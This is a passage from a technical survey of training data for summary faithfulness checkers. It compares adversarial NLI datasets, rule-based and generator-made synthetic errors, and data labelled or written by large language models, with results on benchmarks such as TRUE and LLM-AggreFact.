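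Relying on word overlap is a serious weakness in a checker because summarizers reuse the source's words. The sentence saying that Prince George is due to give birth has almost the same structure as a HANS example.

### Adversarial NLI

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, didn't try to guess which shortcuts a model uses. They paid people to find its mistakes, trained a new model on the results, and repeated the process. Each round of their dataset, ANLI, worked like this:

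1. A crowdworker received a short passage and a target label, for example "contradiction".
2. The worker wrote a hypothesis that fit the label but might fool the current model.
3. The model returned its probabilities. If it chose the right label, the worker could try again, up to five times in round 1 and ten times in later rounds.
4. If the model was wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke ties. Examples that the checkers rejected were thrown out, and writers earned a bonus for confirmed errors.
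5. The researchers trained a stronger model on the old and new data, and started again with new passages.

In one example, the passage defines a melee weapon as one for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." This contradicts the passage, but the model labeled it entailment. As in the airline summary from *MiniCheck*, only part of the sentence is correct.

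The table shows the three rounds. FEVER is a dataset of claims to verify against Wikipedia.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to fool | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Its training data | SNLI, MultiNLI | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Passages | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech, how-to guides and others |
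| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Confirmed model errors, as a share of all examples | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Test accuracy of the model to fool | 0% | 19.3% | 20.4% |
| Test accuracy of RoBERTa trained on everything | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

The test sets contain only examples that a model was confirmed to have got wrong, so the model used in round 1 scores zero on that round's test set. In the later rounds, the researchers switched at random between several copies of RoBERTa, so a single copy gets some of the examples right. Random guessing would score 33%.

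Training on ANLI improves accuracy on ANLI without reducing it on other datasets. When Nie and colleagues replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same amount of ANLI data, accuracy on MultiNLI stayed at about 90%.

It's less clear that the method removes shortcuts. A RoBERTa model trained on all the data but shown only the hypotheses scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Seeing the passage adds 24 points in round 1 but only 2.6 and 1.6 in the others. Nie and colleagues conclude that the later tests are very hard. They rule out poor training data as the cause, since a model trained on ANLI alone gets 86% on MultiNLI. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI performs at chance on ANLI, so the clues in those datasets don't work there. But including ANLI in the training data raises the result above chance, so people who write to fool a model apparently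 leave artifacts too.

The improvements on outside tests are also narrow. Adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on a numerical reasoning test from 62.1% to 80.6% and helped somewhat with antonyms, but accuracy on the negation and word-overlap tests hardly changed. The numerical gain fits the training data, since 38% of the examples analyzed from round 1 depend on numbers or quantities. On average, 58% of the analyzed examples depend on outside knowledge or additional facts, such as that Rwanda has no coast. That may be poor preparation for judging faithfulness, which should depend only on the source.

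### VitaminC, PAWS and WANLI

Other datasets use examples designed to prevent shortcuts. For *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) started from Wikipedia edits that changed a fact. For each edit, annotators wrote one claim that the old sentence supports and the new one refutes, and another with the reverse relationship. One edit updated the sales of Toyota's Prius cars from 4.7 million to 5.264 million. Part of one claim is that the Prius sold more than 5 million units, which is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one. Annotators avoided copying exact figures where they could, so a model has to compare the numbers rather than just match them. Including further edits that annotators made up, the dataset has about 489,000 pairs of claims and evidence.

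Because most claims appear once with each label in this design, the claim alone is nearly useless for predicting the label. Word overlap doesn't help much either, because the two versions of the evidence share almost all their words, so a model has to rely on the edited detail. A model trained on FEVER changed its verdict in only 56% of cases where a change in the evidence should have reversed it. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. The effect on ANLI was smaller. A larger model scored 42.7% after training on VitaminC, compared with 36.4% after training on MultiNLI.

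The most relevant evidence for faithfulness comes from Laban and colleagues, who compared NLI models on whole documents and summaries. A model trained on both MultiNLI and VitaminC scored almost 16 points higher than one trained only on MultiNLI. Small factual edits seem to resemble the mistakes that summarizers make.

PAWS (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) tests sensitivity to word order. Its 108,463 sentence pairs share nearly all their words, and the task is to decide whether they mean the same thing. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" do not. A program produced candidates by swapping words of the same type, such as two place names, and a language model filtered out unnatural results. Most of the true paraphrases came from translating sentences into German and back. BERT, trained on pairs of questions from the website Quora, scored over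 90% on ordinary Quora pairs but 33% on PAWS pairs from the same site. Adding 12,000 PAWS examples to its training raised the PAWS score to 85%, but a model that ignores word order couldn't learn the task.

But what a model learns from PAWS doesn't always transfer. Schuster and colleagues took a model with an F1 of 93 on PAWS and tested it on separating Wikipedia edits that change a fact from those that only change the wording. Its AUC was 0.722, compared with 0.713 for simply measuring how much of the text had changed. They suspect that swapped names don't look much like real edits. Paraphrase is also a stricter relation than support. *TRUE* points out that part of a text can be consistent with the whole without being a paraphrase of it.

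In *WANLI*, Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) used one model to find hard examples and another to write more like them. They trained RoBERTa on MultiNLI and picked out examples where its confidence in the right answer kept changing during training. They grouped each one with four similar examples, which tended to share a pattern of reasoning, and had GPT-3 write new examples that followed the pattern. Then they filtered the results for difficulty and gave them to crowdworkers to label and, if necessary, revise.

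In one case, the pattern was a hypothesis that adds a claim of exclusivity to the premise. GPT-3 wrote a premise calling the old port of Marseille a great center of shipbuilding, and a hypothesis calling it the only place where ships were built. The right label is neutral, and a summarizer could easily overstate its source in the same way. WANLI trains a classifier on whatever kinds of reasoning were difficult for RoBERTa, while VitaminC and PAWS each focus on one feature.

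The final WANLI dataset has 107,885 examples. Training on it instead of MultiNLI, which is four times larger, improved accuracy by 11% on HANS and 9% on ANLI. People revised only 3.5% of the examples, so their main contribution was the labels. When two workers chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one at random, which must have left some errors. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that NLI data written by language models also has artifacts that let hypothesis-only classifiers do well, although Liu and colleagues report fewer of the known artifacts in WANLI than in MultiNLI.

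### The TRUE benchmark

All of these tests use inference or paraphrase data. *TRUE* measures how well the training carries over to outputs that people have checked for faithfulness. Its eleven datasets cover four tasks: summarization (five datasets), dialogue based on a given text (three), fact verification (FEVER and VitaminC) and paraphrase (PAWS). Each example has a source, an output and a yes-or-no label for the whole output. *TRUE* reports AUC on individual outputs, whereas earlier studies often reported how well a method ranks summarization systems, which doesn't show whether a particular summary can be trusted.

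The best single method was a T5 model with 11 billion parameters, trained on ANLI, that processes the whole source and the whole output in one pass:

| Method | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| T5 (11 billion parameters) trained on ANLI | 0.815 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.814 |
| Q², which generates and answers questions | 0.807 |
| BARTScore, the next best method | 0.722 |
| Word overlap (F1) | 0.638 |
| Average of the top three methods' scores | 0.860 |

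These averages exclude FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's NLI model was trained on VitaminC, which contains FEVER examples. The gain from averaging the top three suggests that the three make different mistakes.

The T5 result is impressive for a model with no training on summaries or dialogue, but it doesn't show how much adversarial data helps. A smaller T5 trained on the same data averaged 0.768, so size accounts for almost five points. The comparison didn't include a T5 of the larger size trained only on ordinary NLI data. SummaC, which used a far smaller model and had VitaminC in its training data, did practically as well.

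Performance also varied with the kind of text. On one dialogue dataset, T5's AUC was only 0.727. Steen and colleagues found a likely reason. T5's scores there fell when a reply contained the word "I" (a correlation of −0.40), while the human labels hardly depended on it (−0.03). T5 was giving personal remarks, like the one about loving pancakes, lower scores than they deserved, a fault that Steen and colleagues reduced in a much smaller model. In another dialogue dataset, BEGIN, unsupported replies share noticeably fewer words with the source than supported ones, so plain word overlap scores 0.864, higher than T5's 0.826.

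### When the errors come from language models

The outputs in *TRUE* come from older systems. On LLM-AggreFact, where most of the claims come from recent language models, *MiniCheck* tested a 770-million-parameter Flan-T5 trained on the full ANLI training set. Its balanced accuracy averaged 61.4%, and on summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles it was 51.2%, which is close to guessing. A larger model doesn't seem to be enough, since an 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on 1.7 million NLI examples averaged 61.0%.

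The drop from *TRUE* is smaller than it looks, because balanced accuracy, unlike AUC, depends on a threshold. Another Flan-T5 model in *MiniCheck*, trained on only 21,000 ANLI examples, scored 59.9% with a threshold of 0.5 but 69.1% with a threshold tuned for each dataset, so it ranked claims better than its score at 0.5 suggests. Tuning raised the 11-billion-parameter model only to 62.9%, however, so the threshold doesn't fully explain that model's low score.

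The model in the loop got those 21,000 examples wrong. They are a minority of ANLI's training set, which also includes the examples that the models labelled correctly, more than 80% of the total. Training on the small subset alone worked nearly as well as training on the full set of 163,000, and *MiniCheck* reports that adding more of ANLI to its own training mix was "not effective". Nie and colleagues had also found that training on confirmed errors improved a model much more than training on unconfirmed examples. Most of ANLI's value for this task therefore seems to come from the examples that fooled a model.

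But an example that fools one model may not resemble another model's mistakes. ANLI provides evidence of this in round 3, which people wrote to fool RoBERTa. A RoBERTa model scored 20.4% on that round, while BERT, with the same training data except for FEVER, scored 33.4%, about as well as guessing. The examples are hard for RoBERTa in particular, since BERT is the weaker model on MultiNLI (86% against 91%) and should have done worse if they were simply hard.

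A summarizer differs from RoBERTa far more than BERT does, and its errors aren't designed to fool a classifier. ANLI's writers know the right answer and look for an idiom, a calculation or a piece of geography that the classifier will miss. A language model goes wrong by producing something plausible, perhaps by merging what two speakers said in a long interview. The Wikipedia passages in ANLI's round 1 are 250 to 600 characters long, which leaves little room for errors of that kind.

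Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested adversarial data collection in a randomized experiment. They assigned crowdworkers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool another model, ELECTRA, or ordinary questions, all about the same passages. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets, by 6 to 9 points for RoBERTa, but usually did worse on twelve ordinary datasets from other domains.

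A further comparison separates the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. These are the scores of RoBERTa on questions from the original dataset, after training on 11,300 examples of each kind:

| Training questions | Exactly correct answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.0% |
| Written to fool BERT, chosen at random | 50.6% |
| Written to fool BERT, only those that did | 41.4% |

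Kaushik and colleagues found that training on questions written to fool a model barely lowered scores compared with training on ordinary questions. Keeping only the questions that fooled the model lowered scores by nearly ten points, probably because it left a training set full of unusual questions. Adding the 23,100 original examples to the training data almost closed the gap, with scores of 72.6% for the questions that fooled the model and 73.0% for ordinary ones. Even with those examples added, they found no clear benefit from adversarial questions on datasets from other domains.

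*Dynabench* (2021), which presents a platform for collecting such data, is more optimistic. It cites the ANLI results as evidence that adversarial examples help whatever model people were trying to fool, but recommends mixing them with ordinary data. The harm that Kaushik and colleagues found was in question answering, and training on ANLI did not hurt performance on SNLI or MultiNLI, so the harm may not carry over to faithfulness checkers. Mixing in other data does seem to help these checkers, however. When *MiniCheck* combined the 21,000 ANLI failures with 14,000 synthetic examples designed to resemble the errors of language models, balanced accuracy rose from 59.9% to 74.7%.

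## Training on errors made by rules and by small generators

Paying people to write examples that fool a model is slow. Between 2019 and 2022 several groups tried a cheaper method, in which a program introduces an error into a correct sentence and labels the result unsupported. The program can do this a million times at almost no cost, and the developer knows exactly where each error is.

### FactCC

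The best-known dataset of this kind is FactCC, which Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*. They found that most errors in summarizers' output involved names, numbers and pronouns, so they wrote rules that produce such errors.

Their program picks a random sentence from a news article in the CNN/DailyMail collection. The article supports its own sentence and should also support paraphrases, which the program makes by translating the sentence into another language and back. The program then applies each damaging rule to the original and the paraphrases. It also adds noise to both the supported and the damaged sentences, because summarizers sometimes repeat or drop a word without getting a fact wrong.

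| Change | Before | After | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | three city officials | three municipal officials | Supported |
| Entity swap | Charlton coach Guy Luzon | Charlton coach Bordeaux | Unsupported |
| Number swap | a lien of 12.6 million dollars | a lien of 3.45 million dollars | Unsupported |
| Pronoun swap | his estranged wife | your estranged wife | Unsupported |
| Negation | Snow was predicted | Snow wasn't predicted | Unsupported |
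| Noise | Snow was predicted | Snow was was predicted | Unchanged |

This produced 1,003,355 examples, about half of them unsupported. Kryściński and colleagues trained BERT on them, giving it the whole article and one claim in a single pass. They then tested it on 503 sentences that they had labelled themselves, taken from the output of ten summarizers. It reached a balanced accuracy of 74.2%. BERT scored 51.5% when trained on MultiNLI instead and 52.1% when trained on FEVER, both close to the 50% expected from guessing.

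The comparison put the NLI models at a disadvantage. Kryściński and colleagues removed the neutral examples from MultiNLI and FEVER, so the models' training included no claims that the source doesn't mention. They also gave whole articles to models that had been trained on short premises. In *Falsesum*, Utama, Bambrick and colleagues (2022) ran a fairer test of a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI, using sentences from the same hand-labelled collection. The model scored 57.9% with whole articles but 72.1% when it compared the claim with one article sentence at a time. Adding 100,000 FactCC examples to its training raised the whole-article score to 73.9%. Splitting the article therefore gave most of the same improvement as adding FactCC data, although it needs many more passes through the model.

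FactCC also lost its lead on the sentence-choice test by Falke and colleagues. It chose the incorrect sentence 30.0% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the original BERT model. A year later, other researchers retrained a BERT model on MultiNLI and reduced the error rate to 27.7%.

A second version of FactCC learned from the recorded error positions to highlight the suspect words and the relevant part of the article. Crowdworkers who saw these highlights finished 21% faster, and their agreement (Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.16 to 0.25, which is still low.

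Most of the errors FactCC missed were violations of common sense. People spot these immediately, but Kryściński and colleagues found them hard to turn into rules.

### Labelling grammatical relations

FactCC gives one label to a whole sentence, while Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, label each grammatical relation in it. A dependency parser links every word to the word it depends on, and each link is called an *arc*. In "The council will close the Station Road bridge", one arc makes "council" the subject of "close" and another makes "bridge" its object. In the newspaper story, the council is closing a different bridge, so the first arc is supported but the second is not.

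Goyal and Durrett's model, DAE (dependency arc entailment), encodes the source and the output together. For each arc, it joins the vectors of the two linked words with a vector for the type of relation, and a final layer uses these to estimate the probability that the source supports the arc. The sentence's score is the average of these probabilities. As with SummaC, the average worked better than the minimum, which Goyal and Durrett found very unstable.

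Nobody had labelled arcs by hand, so Goyal and Durrett derived labels from a paraphrasing model. It produced ten ranked paraphrases of each of 20,000 sentences, and they assumed that the lowest-ranked ones were likely to contain errors. They labelled the arcs in the bottom three as follows:

1. An arc that also occurs in the original sentence or in its reference paraphrase is supported.
2. An arc that occurs in neither of these but does occur in the top-ranked paraphrase gets no label, because it could be right or wrong.
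3. Any other arc is unsupported.

The researchers labelled 100 sentence pairs by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones 82% of the time. Some mismatches were harmless synonyms that the procedure had counted as errors.

They also trained a version of DAE on a cruder kind of error, made by swapping random words of the same part of speech. These are the percentages of arcs that each version classified correctly:

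| Trained on | Word swaps | Low-ranked paraphrases | Correct synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 98.5 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 90.2 | 88.4 | 82.9 |

The model trained on word swaps rejected 70% of the arcs in the synonym test, although all of them are supported. In its training data, a changed word always meant an error, so it also rejected harmless changes. The model trained on paraphrases had examples of both good and bad rewording in its training data. It did well even on word swaps, which its training data didn't include, but did slightly worse than the word-swap model on text with added content (74.8% against 80.0%).

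On the sentence-choice test, DAE was wrong 16.4% of the time, almost the same as people, who were wrong 16.1% of the time. Much of this result came from using ELECTRA, a newer encoder than BERT, which was wrong only 18.0% of the time with ordinary MultiNLI training. At some points in its training, the MultiNLI model did better than DAE's best result, but its accuracy on MultiNLI did not predict when. The arc labels clearly helped, since a model trained on the same paraphrases with one label per sentence was wrong 26.1% of the time.

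### Comparing artificial and real errors

In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (2021), Goyal and Durrett next examined whether either kind of artificial error resembles the errors summarizers actually make. They compared errors on CNN/DailyMail with errors on XSum, the collection of BBC articles and one-sentence summaries that Maynez and colleagues had used. XSum summaries are much more *abstractive*, meaning they condense and reword a whole article.

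They hand-sorted the errors in 100 XSum summaries by BART, a leading summarizer at the time, and in 50 CNN/DailyMail summaries from ten systems. They used four groups: wrong names, numbers or dates; wrong events, such as the wrong person doing something; wrong descriptions in other noun phrases; and other errors, including garbled text. They marked errors in the first three groups as intrinsic or extrinsic. They also sorted two sets of artificial errors, one made with FactCC's rules and the other made up of tenth-ranked paraphrases of reference summaries.

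On XSum, 60% of BART's errors were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the article. FactCC's rules can't introduce a new name or number, because every replacement comes from the article. On CNN/DailyMail, only 14% of the summaries had errors. Most were intrinsic errors, which misrepresent what the article says, and they were about events and occurred when a summarizer shortened or merged sentences. One summary said two Delaware boys were in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", but they were in a hospital after a trip there. FactCC's rules produce few errors about events, nearly all by swapping pronouns.

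These proportions are approximate, since the two researchers agreed on which words were errors only 74% of the time. But the differences also appeared when they trained checkers on each kind of data. The table gives the range of balanced accuracy for three models, a sentence classifier and two versions of DAE:

| Training data | New examples of the same artificial errors | Real CNN/DailyMail errors | Real XSum errors |
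|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC's rules | 94–96% | 72–77% | 51–54% |
| Low-ranked paraphrases | 91–98% | 64–72% | 52–54% |
| 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by people | – | 56% at best | 66–79% |

The models learned to detect the artificial errors almost perfectly, but on XSum they were barely better than guessing. Low-ranked paraphrases come from a real generator, but they were no better as training data than the errors made by FactCC's rules. A paraphraser rewrites one sentence, so it rarely makes the kind of errors that come from misinterpreting a long article. Accuracy on artificial errors also rose steadily during training, while accuracy on real ones fluctuated. A developer with only artificial data would therefore have no good way to decide when to stop training.

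Models trained on 2,000 human-labelled summaries did better on XSum than models trained on 40,000 or 50,000 artificial examples. The best model, a DAE trained on the exact words annotators had highlighted as errors, scored 78.7%. When trained with only one label per summary, the sentence classifier scored 65.6% and a modified DAE scored 70.9%.

The modified DAE works out for itself which arcs to blame. If a summary is faithful, all its arcs must be supported. If it's unfaithful, at least one of the arcs that don't occur in the article must be unsupported. Where $p_a$ is the model's probability that arc $a$ is supported, the probability of at least one error among these new arcs is

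$$1 - \prod_{a\ \text{new}} p_a$$

and training pushes this towards 1. For example, if three new arcs have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the result is 1 − 0.162, or 0.838. The easiest way to raise it further is to lower the third probability, so the model learns to blame the most doubtful arc.

But models trained on human labels, like those trained on artificial errors, did poorly on a different collection. The best model trained on XSum labels scored only 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail, well below the models trained with FactCC's rules. Changing the summarizer mattered much less than changing the collection. When Goyal and Durrett tested DAE on XSum summaries from a system absent from its training data, it scored between 74% and 85%, about the same as when the training data included 200 of that system's summaries. These systems had all trained on XSum, where even the reference summaries often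 contain unsupported details, so they probably made similar errors. Still, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) report in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* that DAE was less accurate on newer summarizers, with a balanced accuracy on CNN/DailyMail of 69.7% for the oldest systems and 59.4% for the newest.

DAE was accurate enough on XSum to help train summarizers. Goyal and Durrett used it to find unsupported words in the reference summaries and left those words out of the training objective. Human judges then rated 46.5% of the summarizer's output factual on average, up from 37.4%.

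### Falsesum

Utama and colleagues wanted artificial errors that read like a summarizer's own. The difficulty is that a generator normally needs examples of what it should write, and they had no collection of unfaithful summaries. Falsesum avoids the problem by training a generator only on correct summaries and then withholding the information it needs:

1. A parser extracts phrases from the article and its reference summary. Some describe events ("plead guilty to") and others name the people, things or places involved. The program shuffles them into two lists.
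2. The program blanks out some of these phrases in one sentence of the summary.
3. A small T5 model learns to fill the blanks so as to restore the original sentence. In examples with the code "intrinsic", the right phrases are in the lists. In examples with the code "extrinsic", they aren't, so the model has to guess something plausible.
4. To produce errors, the program removes the right phrases in both cases. With the first code the model picks wrong phrases from the article, and with the second it makes something up.

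Using phrases from the article, the model changed the reference summary "Two Pennsylvania judges plead guilty to federal fraud charges" to "Many of the children face federal fraud charges." In another case, it changed a statement that an alliance was "pressing for action" at a climate conference to an invented claim that the alliance planned to limit emissions.

Utama and colleagues added 100,000 Falsesum examples to MultiNLI and trained RoBERTa on the mixture. They compared it with mixtures that used the same number of examples from other datasets. One of these was DocNLI, which has long premises and gets some of its unsupported claims from a language model that replaces words in summaries. The scores are averages over four benchmarks of news summaries:

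| Training data | Score |
|---|---|
| MultiNLI, whole article | 51.4 |
| MultiNLI, one article sentence at a time | 66.6 |
| MultiNLI + ANLI | 53.2 |
| MultiNLI + DocNLI | 55.4 |
| MultiNLI + FactCC | 69.0 |
| MultiNLI + Falsesum | 74.2 |

Both ANLI and DocNLI have longer premises than MultiNLI, so length alone doesn't explain the gains from FactCC and Falsesum. The kind of error matters too. The score fell by 5.0 points when Utama and colleagues left out the intrinsic errors and by 2.2 points when they left out the extrinsic ones. They point out that intrinsic errors are more common in CNN/DailyMail summaries, which make up most of the test data. Falsesum's examples also come from CNN/DailyMail, so these results don't show whether the method would solve the problem on XSum.

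The improvement came despite many wrong labels. Utama and colleagues checked 200 of the summaries labeled unfaithful and found that 14% of the intrinsic ones and 19% of the extrinsic ones were faithful, for instance because the generator had guessed the missing phrase correctly.

They also trained RoBERTa to separate supported from unsupported claims without seeing the article, as Gururangan and colleagues had done with SNLI. It was right 82.2% of the time on FactCC, 78.5% on DocNLI and 69.4% on Falsesum, where guessing would give 50% to 54%. FactCC's rules produce errors that look wrong even without the source, such as a football coach called Bordeaux or a stray "your". A classifier can learn to flag such odd sentences instead of comparing texts, and it will then miss a fluent error by a good summarizer. Falsesum's errors are harder to detect without the source, but 69.4% is still far above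 chance.

The FactCC-trained model also relied on word overlap. It accepted nearly all test summaries that copied most of their words from the article, and scored close to 50% on them. Falsesum helped most on these summaries.

### Using a summarizer's own mistakes

In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) tried several ways of generating incorrect summaries. They used these to train summarizers rather than checkers, through *contrastive learning*, in which a model is trained on correct and incorrect summaries of the same article and learns to tell them apart. Falsesum pairs each damaged summary with its original for a similar reason, and breaking up the pairs lowered its score by about one point.

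In one of Cao and Wang's examples, the reference summary describes a short-eared owl "found emaciated in Flintshire" that is now recovering. Their methods change it in these ways:

| Method | What becomes of the owl |
|---|---|
| Swap in a name of the same type from the article | Found emaciated in Bettisfield |
| Blank out the name and let BART fill it without the article | Found emaciated in a field in South Yorkshire |
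| Keep the opening words and let a summarizer write the rest | Found emaciated in Nottinghamshire, now at a wildlife centre |
| Keep a summary that the summarizer itself was unsure of | An injured golden owl, found in a former coal mine in Lancashire |

The last method collects summaries in which the summarizer gave a low probability to the start of a name or number, instead of damaging correct sentences. Cao and Wang had found that a low probability there was a sign of invented content. In one summary, BART gave the incorrect "Manchester City" a probability of 0.10 and gave "Wayne", which was true but absent from the article, 0.92. On XSum, training on these summaries gave the best or joint best score on an automatic faithfulness measure, although the differences between methods were tiny.

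Cao and Wang also used FactCC to choose among a summarizer's candidate summaries. On XSum, the average FactCC score rose from 23.9 to 38.5, but a separate measure based on question answering fell slightly. They found that some of the chosen summaries contained peculiar words that happened to score well. Even so, human judges rated the chosen summary more faithful than the usual one in 24% of comparisons and less faithful in 5%.

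### What replaced these methods

Developers now mostly train checkers on errors from large language models, either by having people label real outputs or by having a language model write or mark the errors. For example, to create training data for *PrefixNLI* (2025), the developers first had GPT-4 mark the exact error in machine-written summaries already labeled "unfaithful". They then looked at what their model missed and generated more subtle errors of those kinds.

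Older methods are still used where labelled errors are scarce. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of translation from Sinhala to English, describes a technique that corrupts good sentences and has BART reconstruct them. It also describes the objection that real translation errors differ from the ones this technique produces. In *Mycelium*, a study of hallucination benchmarks, Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue more generally that a synthetic dataset reflects the procedure that created it, so a good score on one may not carry over to natural errors.

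Training on artificial errors sometimes carries over to real ones. *HalluPeer* (2026) trained a checker on errors that a language model had inserted into scientific peer reviews, then tested it on 1,161 real reviews. The checker found all 20 genuine errors, with a false alarm rate of 22.1%, or about 250 false alarms if the rate is per review.

Models trained on human labels also depend on their training data. In *SHAM-Bench*, Huang and Lane (2026) tested a model trained on RAGTruth's human-labelled outputs. Its F1 for finding hallucinated words was 0.84 on RAGTruth's summaries and 0.32 on those in *FaithBench*. *FaithBench* is harder in general, but GPT-5-mini, which had no special training for the task, fell only from 0.54 to 0.39. Few of the words in RAGTruth's training summaries are hallucinated, and the model flagged few words on any dataset. Another checker, PsiloQA, was trained on examples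 of which 96% contained hallucinations, and it flagged far too much.

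## Training data generated by language models

Developers can now get training data by having a large language model label other models' outputs or write new examples, including the source documents. In both cases, they pay for the large model (the *teacher*) once and then run a much smaller checker (the *student*) on every claim.

### Labelling summaries that other models wrote

The rule-based methods started with a correct sentence and damaged it. Gekhman, Herzig and colleagues (2023), in *TrueTeacher*, let summarizers make their own mistakes instead:

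1. They trained T5 models of five sizes, the largest with 11 billion parameters, on XSum's one-sentence summaries.
2. All five models summarized the same CNN/DailyMail articles.
3. FLAN-PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, labelled each summary as consistent or inconsistent with its article.
4. A T5 model with 11 billion parameters learned from these labels and from ANLI.

Using summarizers of several sizes gives a wider range of errors. FLAN-PaLM rejected 14% of the largest summarizer's output as unfaithful and 68% of the smallest's. Model-written summaries can also contain errors that a program that swaps names and numbers would not produce. For example, one article was about a fire truck that sank into a sinkhole after its crew drove to a flooded neighborhood. A summary reversed cause and effect, saying that a firefighter had rescued a truck that sank, "causing extensive flooding".

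The full dataset has 1.4 million summaries, about a third of them labelled inconsistent. On the five summarization datasets in *TRUE*, the student, a T5 model, reached an average AUC of 0.878. The same T5 trained on ANLI alone reached 0.827, and the teacher, FLAN-PaLM, which is about 50 times larger, reached 0.849. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the student beat its teacher because it was trained for a single task, on the kind of text that appears in the tests.

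They also compared their data with older synthetic datasets, using 100,000 examples from each. All the examples came from CNN/DailyMail articles, so tests on XSum show how well the training transfers. These are AUCs for the 11-billion-parameter T5:

| Added to ANLI | CNN/DailyMail tests | XSum tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.811 | 0.850 |
| FactCC | 0.842 | 0.813 |
| Falsesum | 0.878 | 0.754 |
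| TrueTeacher | 0.879 | 0.860 |

Falsesum's good results on CNN/DailyMail do not carry over to XSum, where adding its data makes the checker much worse. TrueTeacher's data was the only kind that helped on both. However, the XSum test is a little easier for TrueTeacher than it looks. The models that generated its summaries were trained on XSum, so its data already includes summaries in that style, although the test articles are new.

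TrueTeacher differs from Falsesum in both its summaries and its labels, and Gekhman and colleagues found that either change alone provides most of the improvement. A classifier trained on ANLI and Falsesum had an average AUC of 0.808 on *TRUE*, compared with 0.864 for one trained on ANLI and TrueTeacher. Relabelling Falsesum's summaries with FLAN-PaLM raised the first score to 0.853. Keeping TrueTeacher's summaries but flipping enough labels to match Falsesum's error rate lowered the second to 0.855.

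The method also works in other languages, since it needs only a summarizer and a teacher that can handle them. Adding 100,000 examples in English, French, Spanish and German improved a multilingual checker in 35 of 45 languages.

### Writing new examples

Labelling requires realistic outputs, which developers don't always have. One of the *MiniCheck* test sets, for example, consists of answers to questions that specialists in 32 fields wrote. *MiniCheck* therefore creates its training examples from scratch, using two methods. Both are meant to produce claims that contain several facts, each of which takes more than one sentence of the source to check.

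The *claim-to-document* method starts with a claim that a person wrote:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that contains all these sentences in its own words, without stating the conclusions.
4. GPT-4 writes more documents, each of which leaves out one sentence. It then checks whether the other sentence of the pair, together with the claim's other facts, still supports the affected fact. If so, the developers discard the document.
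5. The facts are recombined into every possible smaller claim, and each claim is paired with each document.

Take the invented claim "The Mill Street bridge, which opened in 1931, is made of steel." It has two facts, so GPT-4 might write these four sentences:

| Fact | One sentence | The other sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | The bridge opened in the same week as the town's cinema. | The cinema opened in March 1931. |
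| The bridge is made of steel. | Harrow & Sons built the bridge. | Harrow & Sons built only steel bridges. |

There is one document with all four sentences and four documents that each lack one. There are three claims, because each fact can stand alone or they can appear together. If all the documents pass GPT-4's check, this gives 15 labelled examples:

| Document | "Opened in 1931" | "Made of steel" | Both facts |
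|---|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | Supported | Supported | Supported |
| One date sentence missing (two documents) | Unsupported | Supported | Unsupported |
| One steel sentence missing (two documents) | Supported | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Seven of the examples are supported and eight are not. Every claim appears with both labels, as in VitaminC. The examples in the last column also train a model to reject a claim when only one part of it lacks support.

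The *document-to-claim* method starts with a human-written document, which makes the sources more realistic. The developers divide it into three chunks and have GPT-4 summarize each chunk in one sentence. They assume each summary is faithful, because language models rarely make mistakes when summarizing such short texts. They then split the summary into facts and remove the chunk's sentences one at a time. After each removal, a language model decides which facts the remaining text supports. A claim that combines several facts counts as supported only if the remaining text supports all of them.

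If the chunk is the newspaper story about the bridge, GPT-4 might summarize it as "The Mill Street bridge will close and traffic will use the Station Road bridge." Without the story's second sentence, the text still supports the closure but not the diversion, so the summary as a whole is unsupported. The developers also check each summary against the other two chunks of the document, because articles often repeat information in different words and these chunks may indirectly support part of the summary.

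Each method produced about 7,000 examples. Leaving out the claim-to-document examples lowered the best model's balanced accuracy from 74.7% to 72.7%, and leaving out the document-to-claim examples lowered it to 71.5%. The developers also tried simpler versions, in which GPT-4 directly wrote supporting and non-supporting documents or inserted errors into summaries. A model trained on the simplified document-to-claim data did worse than chance on new claim-to-document examples, which suggests that the more elaborate procedure is necessary.

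The same 14,000 examples improved AlignScore, which had already trained on 4.7 million. Its balanced accuracy rose from 70.4% to 72.7%.

### LLM-AggreFact in 2024

*MiniCheck* also introduced LLM-AggreFact, which at the time combined ten datasets with human labels:

| Text to check | Datasets |
|---|---|
| News summaries by specially trained summarizers | AggreFact-CNN, AggreFact-XSum |
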